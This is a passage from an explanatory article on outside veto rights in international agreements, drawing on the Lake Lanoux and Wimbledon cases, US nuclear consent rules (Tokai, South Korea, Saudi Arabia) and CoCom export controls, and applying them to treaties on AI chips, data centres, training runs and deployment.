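# Third-party veto rights in international agreements on AI compute and deployment

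## What an outside veto is

An outside veto is a binding power to stop a decision within a state's own jurisdiction, held by a party other than that state. The holder may be another state, a group of allies or an international body. Governments have accepted outside vetoes over nuclear fuel, exports, weapons and narcotic drugs, sometimes in exchange for supplies or alliance membership, and sometimes because they had lost a war. Proposals to govern artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty would extend outside vetoes to chips, data centres and AI systems.

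Most promises that states make to each other about their own projects are weaker than a veto right. They promise to tell a neighbour what they plan, or to hear its objections before they start. The difference becomes clear when two governments disagree, as France and Spain did over Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees.

Lake Lanoux is in the French Pyrenees and drains into the Carol, a river whose water 18,000 farmers in Spain used. In the 1950s France proposed to dam the lake, send its water down another valley to generate electricity, and return the same amount to the Carol before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that France could not begin without its agreement. The arbitrators in *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957) disagreed. They reasoned that if prior agreement were required and the two states failed to agree, France would lose the right to act alone on its own territory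 because of another state's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". They wrote that this amounts to a "right of veto", and that a tribunal should accept so serious a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence. The two countries' 1866 agreement obliged France only to give notice and to protect the interests at stake. The tribunal reasoned that if the drafters had wanted to require consent, they would not have stopped at notice.

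Notice and consultation still have legal force. The upstream state has to consider the other side's interests and satisfy them as far as its own interests allow, and it can incur sanctions if it breaks off talks without justification or delays them abnormally. But once it has done this in good faith, it can build.

The case also shows how a veto can creep in by accident. In 1949 the two sides had agreed to leave the lake as it was until both governments decided otherwise, while a joint commission of engineers studied the question. Spain relied on that promise. The Arbitral Tribunal held that it had lapsed once the commission ceased to do useful work, because a standstill of indefinite length would have made the works themselves depend on Spanish agreement. France had been more careful with the next commission, in November 1955, and gave it three months to reach a conclusion before France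 resumed its freedom of action. (The two governments later concluded an *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* on the lake anyway.)

When a state loses a vote inside an organisation, the result is an outside veto only if the other members can stop something the state would otherwise do at home under its own law. Losing a vote on the organisation's budget does not qualify, because that decision was never the state's alone. Where the other members do hold a veto, the state's own say in the decision weakens the veto but does not remove it.

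### One data centre under three rules

Suppose state A wants to build a large data centre, and a treaty gives state B some say in the matter.

Under a notification rule, A sends B the location, the planned size and the starting date. B may protest or ask for talks, and A may have a duty to attend them. A can build whether B stays silent or objects to the end.

Under tacit approval, the veto holder's silence past a deadline counts as approval. Suppose A files its plan on 1 March and the treaty gives B 90 days to object. If B objects by 30 May, the project stops; otherwise, A may start work on 31 May. B has a real veto, but it needs staff who can review a technical file in time to use it. The parties are likely to dispute when the 90 days began, because B will want to say that the file was incomplete. If the treaty lets B restart the period with each new question, the deadline loses most of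 its purpose.

Prior consent forbids A to act until B, the veto holder, approves. B can therefore block the act simply by not replying, and need not refuse or give a reason. For a data center, a year without an answer may have much the same effect as a refusal, because newer chips will soon outclass its own.

A and B can relax a prior consent requirement by agreeing on advance consent, where B approves a whole programme once and A does not have to request approval for each act. For example, B might approve all data centres below a certain size on named sites for ten years. This lets A plan ahead, but B gives up most of its leverage at the start unless it keeps a right to withdraw the approval.

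### Seven questions to ask of any veto

The label "veto" hides most of what matters to the state that lives under one. Seven questions bring it out.

- **Who holds it?** With a group, what counts is the blocking vote, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision. If one vote is enough, every member has a veto of its own.
- **What does it cover?** A veto over the export of one kind of machine is a much smaller thing than a veto over an industry.
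- **What triggers it?** It may be a request from the state, a project that passes a certain size, or a complaint by the holder.
- **What does silence mean?** The data centre shows how much can turn on this.
- **On what grounds may the holder refuse?** If the treaty lists the grounds, the state has something to argue with. Without a list, it faces the arbitrary opposition that worried the Lake Lanoux arbitrators.
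- **Is there an appeal?** If there is, the holder's refusal is only the first decision, and whoever hears the appeal has the last word.
- **How does either side leave?**

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets default rules for leaving a treaty. A party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party generally cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give twelve months' notice. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A state cannot use its own domestic law to excuse non-performance. A government that accepts a veto but forgets to include an exit clause will therefore probably be bound by it for longer than it intended.

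### Third parties and third states

In "third-party veto", "third party" means a party outside the state making the decision. That party will usually have signed the agreement that creates the veto. In treaty law, by contrast, a "third State" is one that is not a party to the treaty.

Under Articles 34 to 36 of the United Nations convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The state must expressly accept an obligation in writing, but the law presumes its assent to a right until it indicates otherwise. The commentary *Article 34* grounds the need for consent in the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that the rule is not absolute. A treaty rule can, for instance, come to bind third states as customary law.

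As a result, two AI powers can more easily give a third country a veto than impose one on it. A treaty between them cannot require a third country to get their approval before building data centres; on paper, at least, that country can ignore the requirement until it accepts it in writing. But they can give the third country a veto over their own data centres, which it can accept without signing anything. If they intended that right to be irrevocable, they cannot later revoke it without the third country's agreement.

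The 1969 convention covers treaties between states. If the veto holder is an international body that signs the agreement, the relevant text is the parallel *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties Between States and International Organizations* (1986).

### The Wimbledon judgment

Some people object that a sovereign state cannot sign away decisions of this kind at all. The standard legal answer is a century old.

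On 21 March 1921 the director of traffic at the Kiel Canal turned away the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company. The ship was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and banned the transit of arms to either side. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan brought a case against Germany. Germany argued, among other things, that it could not have renounced in advance its right to act as a neutral, because that right was an essential part of its sovereignty.

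In *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany and ordered it to pay about 140,749 francs with interest. The Court held that a treaty obligation restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights but is not an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". Three of the twelve judges dissented.

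This argument seems right. A state that could not bind itself would have less power than one that could, since nobody would have reason to trade anything for its promises. But the argument shows only that a state may bind itself, and it leaves open several questions that are important for vetoes.

The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that an unclear promise limiting a state's sovereignty may be read narrowly, but never in a way that contradicts its plain terms. Together with the Lake Lanoux award, this means that a state that wants a veto over another should get it in explicit words.

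Germany's duty was also fixed, since it knew in 1919 that it would have to let ships through. An outside veto binds a state to a decision that somebody else has yet to make. Austria had this kind of obligation after the First World War. Under the Treaty of Saint-Germain, it needed the consent of the Council of the League of Nations for anything that might compromise its independence. When Austria and Germany planned a customs union in 1931, the Council asked the same court whether the plan was compatible with Austria's obligations. The judges found, by eight votes to seven, that it was incompatible with a related protocol of 1922. The two governments had dropped the plan two days earlier, according to a minister's reply to the House of Commons in the UK Parliament's *HC Deb 16 September 1931 vol 256 cc812-3* (1931).

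Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the judges in that case, had dissented in *Wimbledon* and now tried to distinguish a state that binds itself from one that is subject to another. In *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*, he wrote that restrictions, however heavy, leave a state independent as long as they do not place it under the legal authority of another state. He had in mind a relation in which one state can legally impose its will and the other must submit. A state that accepts a veto over a single class of decisions would probably still be independent under this test, because the holder can forbid but cannot command. It is much less clear whether a state that has accepted twenty such vetoes would be. Protectorates were the extreme case. The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) quotes the *Wimbledon* sentence and then adds that protected states usually had no capacity to make treaties of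 their own, which suggests that a state can lose the right to bind itself.

Consent is a further difficulty, because Germany and Austria both took on their obligations in peace treaties after a defeat. Schücking, the German judge in the *Wimbledon* case, argued in his dissent (*Opinion dissidente de M. Schücking*, 1923) that vague terms should count against the victors, who had declined to make them precise. Modern law goes further, and under the United Nations convention a treaty is void if a state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The article mentions force but not economic pressure, so on its face, a country that accepts a veto because it cannot get advanced chips any other way has still consented.

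Schücking also argued that such a right must sometimes give way to the vital interests of the state bound by it. German workers had already tried to stop munitions trains, and no ship could pass the canal's locks without German labour. The majority allowed no such exception where the treaty's words were clear. A government facing a veto in a crisis will probably make the same argument as Schücking, so parties that want an emergency exception should write it into the treaty.

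The judgment also does not help determine whether the bargain is worth the freedom of decision, secrecy, time or standing that a state loses by accepting outside authority.

### Where a veto could attach to AI

Developers train a modern AI system by running a very large computation that adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until the system performs well on a large amount of data. Deployment means putting the trained system to use, inside an organisation or for the public. Both training and deployment need compute, or computing capacity, which in practice consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres.

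The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, it uses. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^21 in a hundred days, and ten thousand such chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^25. Real runs fall short of these totals because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes compute as the easiest of the main AI inputs to control because it is a physical asset, unlike data and algorithms. AI chips can also come from only a few places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore favours tracking chips from the factory onwards over hunting for secret data centres.

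A veto could apply at several stages between chip and public product. The earliest is the export of chips. A state that refuses to sell chips from its own territory is only deciding its own affairs. It exercises an outside veto when it claims a say over where the buyer sends the chips next or what the buyer does with them, and its allies hold one if they can block its sale. The next stage is the data centre, which inspectors can visit and whose chips they can count.

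A veto over training runs would forbid any run above an agreed number of FLOP without the holder's approval. This is harder to police. Scher and Thiergart warn that many small sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, might carry out one large run together. Better algorithms also keep increasing what a given amount of compute can do, so a threshold that seems safe at signing may not stay safe for long.

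Inspection fits the definition less obviously. What the outside party stops here is the state's decision to keep inspectors out.

The last point at which a holder could use a veto is release, by forbidding a developer to deploy a finished system. By then the developer already has the system and may be using it internally. Monitoring deployment requires knowing about every running copy, so Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data centre.

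A veto holder could check compliance much more easily at some of these points than at others. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, provided the sender accepts the risk of misuse. They judge that verifying rules about what a data centre computes would first take some years of serious effort. A veto over chip exports could therefore work with existing means, while a veto over training runs would for now depend heavily on the honesty of the state subject to it.

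## United States consent over other countries' nuclear fuel

A country that buys reactors or reactor fuel from the United States agrees to give Washington a veto over some of what it later does with them. By January 2019 the United States had 26 such agreements, covering 49 countries, Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*.

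The veto mainly concerns enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises natural uranium's share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent, and the same machines can make both. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb.

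### What a partner has to promise

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows significant civilian nuclear exports (reactors, their critical parts and their fuel) only to partners that have a cooperation agreement with the United States. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for the US Congress, lists nine guarantees that a state without recognised nuclear weapons must give.

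Several of these are conditions on use. The partner must permanently keep everything it receives under IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting), protect it from theft, and use none of it for explosives or any military purpose. It must also accept safeguards on all its other nuclear material. If the partner detonates a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand its goods back, along with any weapons-usable material the partner made with them.

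The United States has a veto because the partner promises to get US approval before any retransfer, enrichment or reprocessing, and before storing separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A final guarantee applies all these conditions to anything the partner builds or produces with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States.

These rights cover more than the exported goods. If a partner buys an American reactor and runs it on Australian uranium, the plutonium that forms in the fuel is subject to US consent because American equipment helped to produce it. If exports of AI chips carried similar rights, the buyer would need the seller's consent for what it did with any AI system trained on them. But section 123 does not require a partner to get consent to enrich another supplier's uranium in its own plant, if that plant was built and is run without American technology. A partner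 that can buy elsewhere can therefore avoid much of the veto.

Congress also reviews each new agreement. An ordinary agreement can enter into force after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. If the president has exempted the agreement from any of the nine guarantees, Congress must instead vote to approve it. Kerr and Nikitin classify every section 123 agreement now in force as ordinary.

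### From fuel rod to reprocessing request

When a utility in a partner country buys low-enriched uranium fuel from an American supplier, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license the export before the fuel ships. The commission checks, among other things, that IAEA safeguards will cover the fuel and that the partner has agreed not to use it in explosives and not to retransfer or reprocess it without approval.

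The rod then spends a few years in a reactor, where neutrons turn part of its uranium into plutonium. That plutonium has never been in the United States, but the consent right covers it. The utility can take the rod out and leave it in a cooling pool without asking to reprocess anything. If it wants the plutonium, its government has to go to Washington, where section 131 of the same act sets out what follows:

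1. The Secretary of Energy must determine that the arrangement will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", publish that finding, and wait at least 15 days.
2. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Secretary of State, Energy or Defense thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to proliferation, the Secretary of State has 60 days to prepare an assessment. The Secretary of Energy cannot go ahead without it.
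3. Because the request involves reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy also reports the reasons for it to two congressional committees and waits 15 days of continuous session.
4. If the plant had not processed spent fuel before 10 March 1978, the Secretaries of State and Energy must judge that the arrangement will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They have to give most weight to "timely warning", meaning that the United States would learn of a diversion well before the partner could turn the material into a bomb.

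Sending the rod to a plant in a third country also requires approval for the retransfer. The same procedure applies to any onward shipment of more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium from that plant.

All these waiting periods restrain American officials who want to approve a request. None of the steps that Kerr and Nikitin describe sets a deadline for the United States to answer, so if it does nothing, the fuel rod stays in the pool. The grounds for refusal are also very broad, and a partner would struggle to prove that its request is harmless to American security.

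### The dispute over Tokai

Congress wrote most of these procedures in 1978, just after a dispute with Japan showed how much trouble a consent right can cause the government that holds it.

In 1977 Japan was about to open its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai-mura. The plant would process spent fuel of US origin, so Japan needed American consent. President Jimmy Carter, who took office that January, wanted to stop the spread of reprocessing after India's 1974 nuclear test, and at first he opposed starting the plant at all. In February an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat that people were wrong to think reactor-grade plutonium was unfit for weapons, according to The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013).

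Japan based its case on energy security. It got 75 percent of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states, according to the State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, and the 1973 Arab oil embargo was recent. The American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, later recalled that Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda had called the matter one of "life or death".

Mansfield did much to change Carter's mind. Soon after arriving in Tokyo, he told Carter that halting the plant would damage relations and urged a prompt compromise, according to declassified papers reported in The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003). Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) recorded in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* that Mansfield had called Tokai the most critical issue between the two countries. Carter had him tell Fukuda that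 the president would be personally involved. Meanwhile, a joint technical group spent two weeks in Japan looking for ways to run the plant that both governments could accept.

The turning point in the talks came at the end of August, when Japan offered to delay building a second plant, which would have converted the separated plutonium into a form usable as fuel. Gerard Smith, Carter's non-proliferation envoy, called this a "very important concession" in his cable home, *Significance of the Japanese Offer to Delay Construction* (1977). Under the September settlement, Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel and would store the plutonium for an initial two years without converting it. *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan* reports that Japan also endorsed the American view that plutonium posed a serious proliferation danger and that its early commercial use should be avoided.

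The 99 tonnes was a fixed allowance, and the two governments had to negotiate again each time an allowance ran out. By 1979 Smith himself wanted to let Japan reprocess without asking permission. He feared that close allies had come to see the United States as an "unreliable" supplier, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*. In January 1981 Washington allowed another 50 tons, and in return Japan agreed not to take steps towards a new reprocessing plant before June, as the State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981) records. That October the Reagan administration relaxed American control over the existing plant. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Mansfield had called the restrictions a thorn in Japan's side and said Washington should remove them completely, while Senator John Glenn opposed making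 "an exception for Japan".

Carter could legally have blocked the plant by doing nothing. He settled because a refusal would have done too much damage to relations with an ally he needed. The veto led to delays, mainly to the conversion plant, and to new negotiations whenever the permitted amount of fuel ran out.

### Advance consent and renunciation

Japan also sent spent fuel abroad, and the first request under the 1978 law was for a shipment to Britain for reprocessing. The United States approved it and decided such transfers case by case for the next ten years. In 1988, a revised agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years to send spent fuel to Europe, and a separate arrangement did the same for bringing the plutonium home by sea. The 1988 agreement also covers reprocessing of spent fuel from Japan's civilian programme (Arms Control Association, 2026). Its initial 30-year term ended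 in 2018, and it now continues until one side terminates it.

The United States has given similar "blanket consent" to the 27-state European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) under an agreement that renews automatically for five years at a time. Its initial 30-year term ended in April 2026.

India's version is narrower. Its 2008 agreement grants consent to reprocess, but India must first build a new national facility under IAEA safeguards. A 2010 arrangement covers two such facilities and lets American officials inspect how India protects them. If India wants a third for fuel from American-supplied reactors, the US executive branch must submit a new arrangement to Congress. India can therefore plan around the two facilities, while the United States keeps its veto over expansion.

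Advance consent matters a great deal for reprocessing because few governments would want to build a plant if each batch of fuel needed new approval from the current US administration.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted stricter terms than either arrangement. Under its 2009 agreement, it may not possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities or carry out either activity on its territory. The ban covers uranium from any supplier, which closes the gap left by section 123. Because the UAE cannot request permission, the United States has no consent to withhold, so the UAE's promise is better described as a renunciation than as an outside veto. If the UAE breaks that promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of U.S. material and equipment.

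American officials hoped that other countries would follow, and in 2010 a State Department spokesman called the agreement "the gold standard". Few did, though the Arms Control Association counts Taiwan's 2013 agreement as a second case. In December 2013 the Obama administration announced that it would not require every partner to renounce enrichment and reprocessing. On this point, Vietnam's 2014 agreement has only a statement in its preamble that the country intends to rely on the international fuel market.

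### South Korea's written-consent rule

South Korea has 26 reactors and exports nuclear technology, but it needs written US consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel covered by its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The current agreement took effect in November 2015 and runs to November 2035, with automatic five-year renewals. It allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a high-level joint commission agrees, but the United States opposed any use of this provision for years.

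Donald Trump dropped that opposition in November 2025 as part of a much larger deal. According to *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026), the two governments' joint fact sheet combined $350 billion of South Korean investment, tariff concessions, American backing for nuclear-powered submarines, and a path towards civilian enrichment and reprocessing. The United States supported a process that could lead to enrichment and reprocessing, but did not consent to either.

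The first talks took place on 2 and 3 June 2026. According to The Standard, South Korea's Foreign Ministry said that enrichment and reprocessing were "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and that the submarines, being military, would need a separate agreement. The two sides agreed to work towards substantive results as soon as possible. But by November the security talks had effectively stalled since that meeting, and South Korea's presidential National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects were the reason. The fact sheet does not make any part legally conditional on another, but in practice Seoul's progress on nuclear fuel depends on its spending in the United States.

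In the autumn an American official told reporters in Seoul that there was scope for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but "a lot of issues" to work through, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. Congress may be another obstacle, because any revised agreement has to go through the 90-day review and the Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Senator Edward Markey and three Democratic colleagues wrote to Trump in January 2026 urging strict safeguards in any new agreement with South Korea.

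### The Saudi agreement

In July 2026, while the South Korean talks were stalled, the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia, which has yet to start its first power reactor. Uranium under the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would be limited to 5 per cent, or to 20 per cent after a further study.

The difference between those limits is smaller than it looks. Enriching natural uranium to 5 per cent uranium-235 takes about 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, and enriching it to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of that work. These figures come from the standard formula for enrichment work and assume that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

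Press reports describe what would happen after the study. If the study favours enrichment, an American company would build and run the plant, reportedly as a "black box" whose technology Saudi staff could not see. If it does not, Saudi Arabia could not enrich uranium for ten years, either alone or with foreign partners, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. The public text does not contain these details, but the Arms Control Association suspects they may be in one of two classified side letters.

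If the reports are right, the ten-year bar would go further than section 123 requires, because it would also stop Saudi Arabia from enriching its own uranium with, say, Chinese machines. But the bar would expire, while the UAE's promise has no such early end date. If the United States refused after the study, the ten-year bar would begin. Once it ended, Saudi Arabia could enrich with another supplier's help, under less American oversight than if Washington had agreed.

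The agreement also leaves out the Additional Protocol, an IAEA arrangement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. The two governments instead negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA would carry out extra inspections only at sites involved in the cooperation.

On 23 July, a day after announcing the deal, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The deal's text does not mention the accords, and Saudi Arabia has long said it would join only if Israel accepted a clear path to Palestinian statehood. A partner therefore cannot rely much on the grounds written in a statute. The holder of a consent right can demand something unrelated to nuclear fuel, and the partner has no obvious way to object.

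Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August without that condition. House Democrats introduced a resolution to block it in September, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Markey did the same on 15 October, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). At the start of December, a Senate vote was imminent, and aides in both parties expected it to be close. But WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report, said the agreement would take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted against it, and that Trump could veto their resolution. Congress has never passed a resolution against a civil nuclear agreement, The Straits Times' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* noted. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026)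 argues that the next Congress could still make the agreement hard to carry out.

### Has the veto held back proliferation?

Supporters of strict consent rules argue that enrichment is hard to detect, so it is safer to keep the technology from spreading than to monitor it afterwards. Centrifuges can operate in small or underground sites, and the Arms Control Association cites Iran and North Korea as evidence that outsiders may struggle to find them. The association adds that the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a state without nuclear weapons. It also warns that technology could leak from a black box facility, or that the host could seize the facility. It is especially worried about Saudi Arabia because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb "as soon as possible".

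South Korea is the best evidence that the veto has some effect. It has a large reactor fleet and a strong commercial motive to make its own fuel, and it claims to have the technical ability, yet it imports all of its enriched uranium. Its alliance with the United States surely contributes to that restraint, but without the veto South Korea would probably have built an enrichment plant by now.

Japan is weaker evidence. During the Carter years, a National Security Council memo warned that Japan's reprocessing plans would produce far more plutonium than the world could use. Japan went on to accumulate 48 tons, according to the History News Network. The veto did not prevent this because Washington had consented in advance. Japan has not built a bomb even with this stockpile, so something other than American control over its plutonium must be holding it back.

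The veto largely did not apply to the countries that caused the most alarm. Iraq and North Korea pursued weapons in secret, and a consent right is of little use against an undeclared plant. The veto's effect is also hard to isolate, because states that sign section 123 agreements have usually accepted IAEA safeguards and want good relations with Washington, and many of them would probably have stayed non-nuclear anyway. The veto seems to have slowed the spread of fuel plants among dependent partners, but the evidence that it has prevented nuclear weapons is much weaker.

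### Does unequal treatment weaken it?

Many South Koreans regard the current arrangement as a double standard. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) says that South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 13 years before Saudi Arabia, ratified the Additional Protocol in 2004 and has complied with safeguards throughout. The editorial argues that there is "no credible reason" to keep restricting an ally with a better record if Washington can consider enrichment in Saudi Arabia. It calls for South Korea to have the same freedom as Japan and says that South Korean enrichment would reduce Western dependence on rival suppliers.

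Some in Seoul also doubt that the rule is only about weapons. Chung Bum-jin, a professor of nuclear engineering, told the Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington is reluctant to let potential rivals catch up in a prestigious technology. The Saudi agreement may reinforce that suspicion, since it favours American suppliers and could bring Westinghouse tens of billions of dollars in reactor sales.

Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in the 2013–2015 talks with Seoul, calls the Saudi agreement the first exception in 50 years and warns that other supplier countries can now make similar exceptions for their own friends. His claim that it is the first is overstated, because India got an agreement without accepting safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and Japan and Euratom have for decades had consents that South Korea lacks.

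That history is also evidence against a simple story of erosion. South Korea knew the terms Japan had and still accepted the written-consent rule again in 2015. Trump changed his position on South Korean enrichment eight months before the Saudi signing, so the signing cannot have caused the change. A South Korean official also told reporters that it was hard to compare South Korea with Saudi Arabia, and stressed that American companies would control any Saudi plant, whereas Seoul wants to run its own.

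Bargaining power explains the differences better than precedent does. Jun Bong-geun, president of the Korean Nuclear Policy Society, points out that Riyadh can threaten to turn to China or Russia and can offer American companies a new market. South Korea has already built its reactors and has less to offer. Jun also says it is harder for Washington to agree because about seven in ten South Koreans tell pollsters that they want nuclear weapons.

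Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the Saudi terms on similar grounds. "We're not the only show in town", he said, according to ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). If he is right, the veto will weaken as other suppliers improve, even if Washington applies it to every country alike. The Arms Control Association doubts that the competition is that strong. Russia and China already cooperate with Saudi Arabia, but neither has supplied enrichment technology, and both may prefer to sell reactors with the fuel included.

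South Korea has so far responded to unequal treatment by asking for better terms rather than defying the consent rule. But each exception makes a refusal harder to defend on principle, so the United States has to rely more on its power as a supplier and protector.

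## CoCom: allies' vetoes over each other's exports

The United States alone holds its consent rights over nuclear fuel, but during the Cold War it shared a veto over exports with its allies. Members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) agreed not to sell certain goods to communist countries unless every other member approved. Belgium, for example, could in principle stop the sale of a British computer to Poland.

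### A committee without a treaty

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. By 1953 West Germany, Japan and six others had joined. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality, though they cooperated informally.

CoCom's members never signed a treaty. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), doubted that they had ever put their understanding in writing. They had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions, and the committee could not punish them. It worked in secret, partly because publicity might have forced some governments to leave. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

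A CoCom refusal worked much like an outside veto because each government licensed its own exports and had promised to withhold the licence. It was not strictly a veto, since it did not bind anyone in law. A government that wanted to sell anyway could claim a "national interest exception", but a State Department official counted only about 12 of these in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it dealt with other governments directly.

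CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three parts. Members needed an exception to sell goods in the first part. They could sell goods in the second up to a fixed quantity, and goods in the third if they monitored the use and reported the sale.

CoCom did not publish its lists, but researchers estimated their length from national lists and interviews. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It shrank to 118 by July 1958 and had 149 in 1976. A single item could cover a lot of equipment, and the list Britain published for its exporters in 1966 filled 15 pages of fine print.

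### How a request moved through the system

A British company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Poland applied to its own government for a licence. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for a one-time exception.

National delegates met in Paris every week to consider these requests. CoCom's *A United Kingdom Proposal to Export a Computer to Poland* (1960) records a discussion on 7 and 25 April 1960, in which the chairman asked the delegations for their governments' views on a British analogue computer. The Belgian delegate had no objection, since Britain had used a special exceptions procedure for Poland.

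Each government decided how to instruct its delegate. In Washington, officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury reviewed the request, with advice from the CIA. They considered the machine's specifications, the buyer, the proposed use, and whether the buyer could get something similar outside CoCom. If they disagreed, the request went to successively more senior officials.

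CoCom was supposed to decide on a request within 18 days. If it did not, it automatically rescheduled the request for two weeks later, and the requesting government could then allow further extensions of a week at a time. The decision still had to be unanimous, so a missed deadline did not count as tacit approval.

The United States missed these deadlines more often than any other member. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the American delegation often could not explain the delay, and that some American export officials did not know the deadlines existed.

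By the mid-1980s CoCom reviewed computers differently depending on how fast they processed data. According to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, the most powerful machines still needed the agreement of all 15 members. Those in the band below went through a 30-day review that was supposed to favour approval if the buyer was suitable. American officials disagreed about what an objection meant in this lower band. The Defense Department thought one objection would stop the sale, while a Commerce official said it was unclear on what grounds a member could object or whether an objection was "an automatic veto". A treaty that set different rules for AI training runs above and below a FLOP threshold could easily have the same problem.

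### Who asked and who objected

CoCom approved most requests. The figures below come from the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Filed by the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 567 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 798 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 457 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 419 |

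The United States wanted the strictest embargo, yet it filed about two-fifths of the requests for exceptions. One reason was that American companies led the world in computers, which accounted for 63 per cent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977. CoCom refused no American requests in these four years. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977.

Every member formally had the same veto, but only one used it much. CoCom refused about 3 per cent of the 1977 requests, and another 16 per cent were still pending. The refusal rate understates the veto's effect because it leaves out requests that governments withdrew and sales that exporters never proposed, expecting an objection.

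### Two computers for Serpukhov

At the end of the 1960s the British company International Computers Limited (ICL) agreed to sell two 1906A computers, worth more than £5 million, to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow. The British government had helped to create ICL as a national champion, and the company hoped for orders of £50 million to £100 million across Eastern Europe over five years.

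ICL's managing director told a parliamentary committee in 1970 that the company was often unsure whether it had won a Soviet order, because customers often insisted on ordering machines that the embargo did not allow. The remark appears in press cuttings in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971).

ICL also depended on American suppliers, including Motorola and Fairchild, for parts, which gave the United States a second veto. Under American law, a foreign company needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to re-export American goods, as if it were an American company. Washington could also cut off ICL's supply of parts. The United States still claims a say over re-exports of AI chips.

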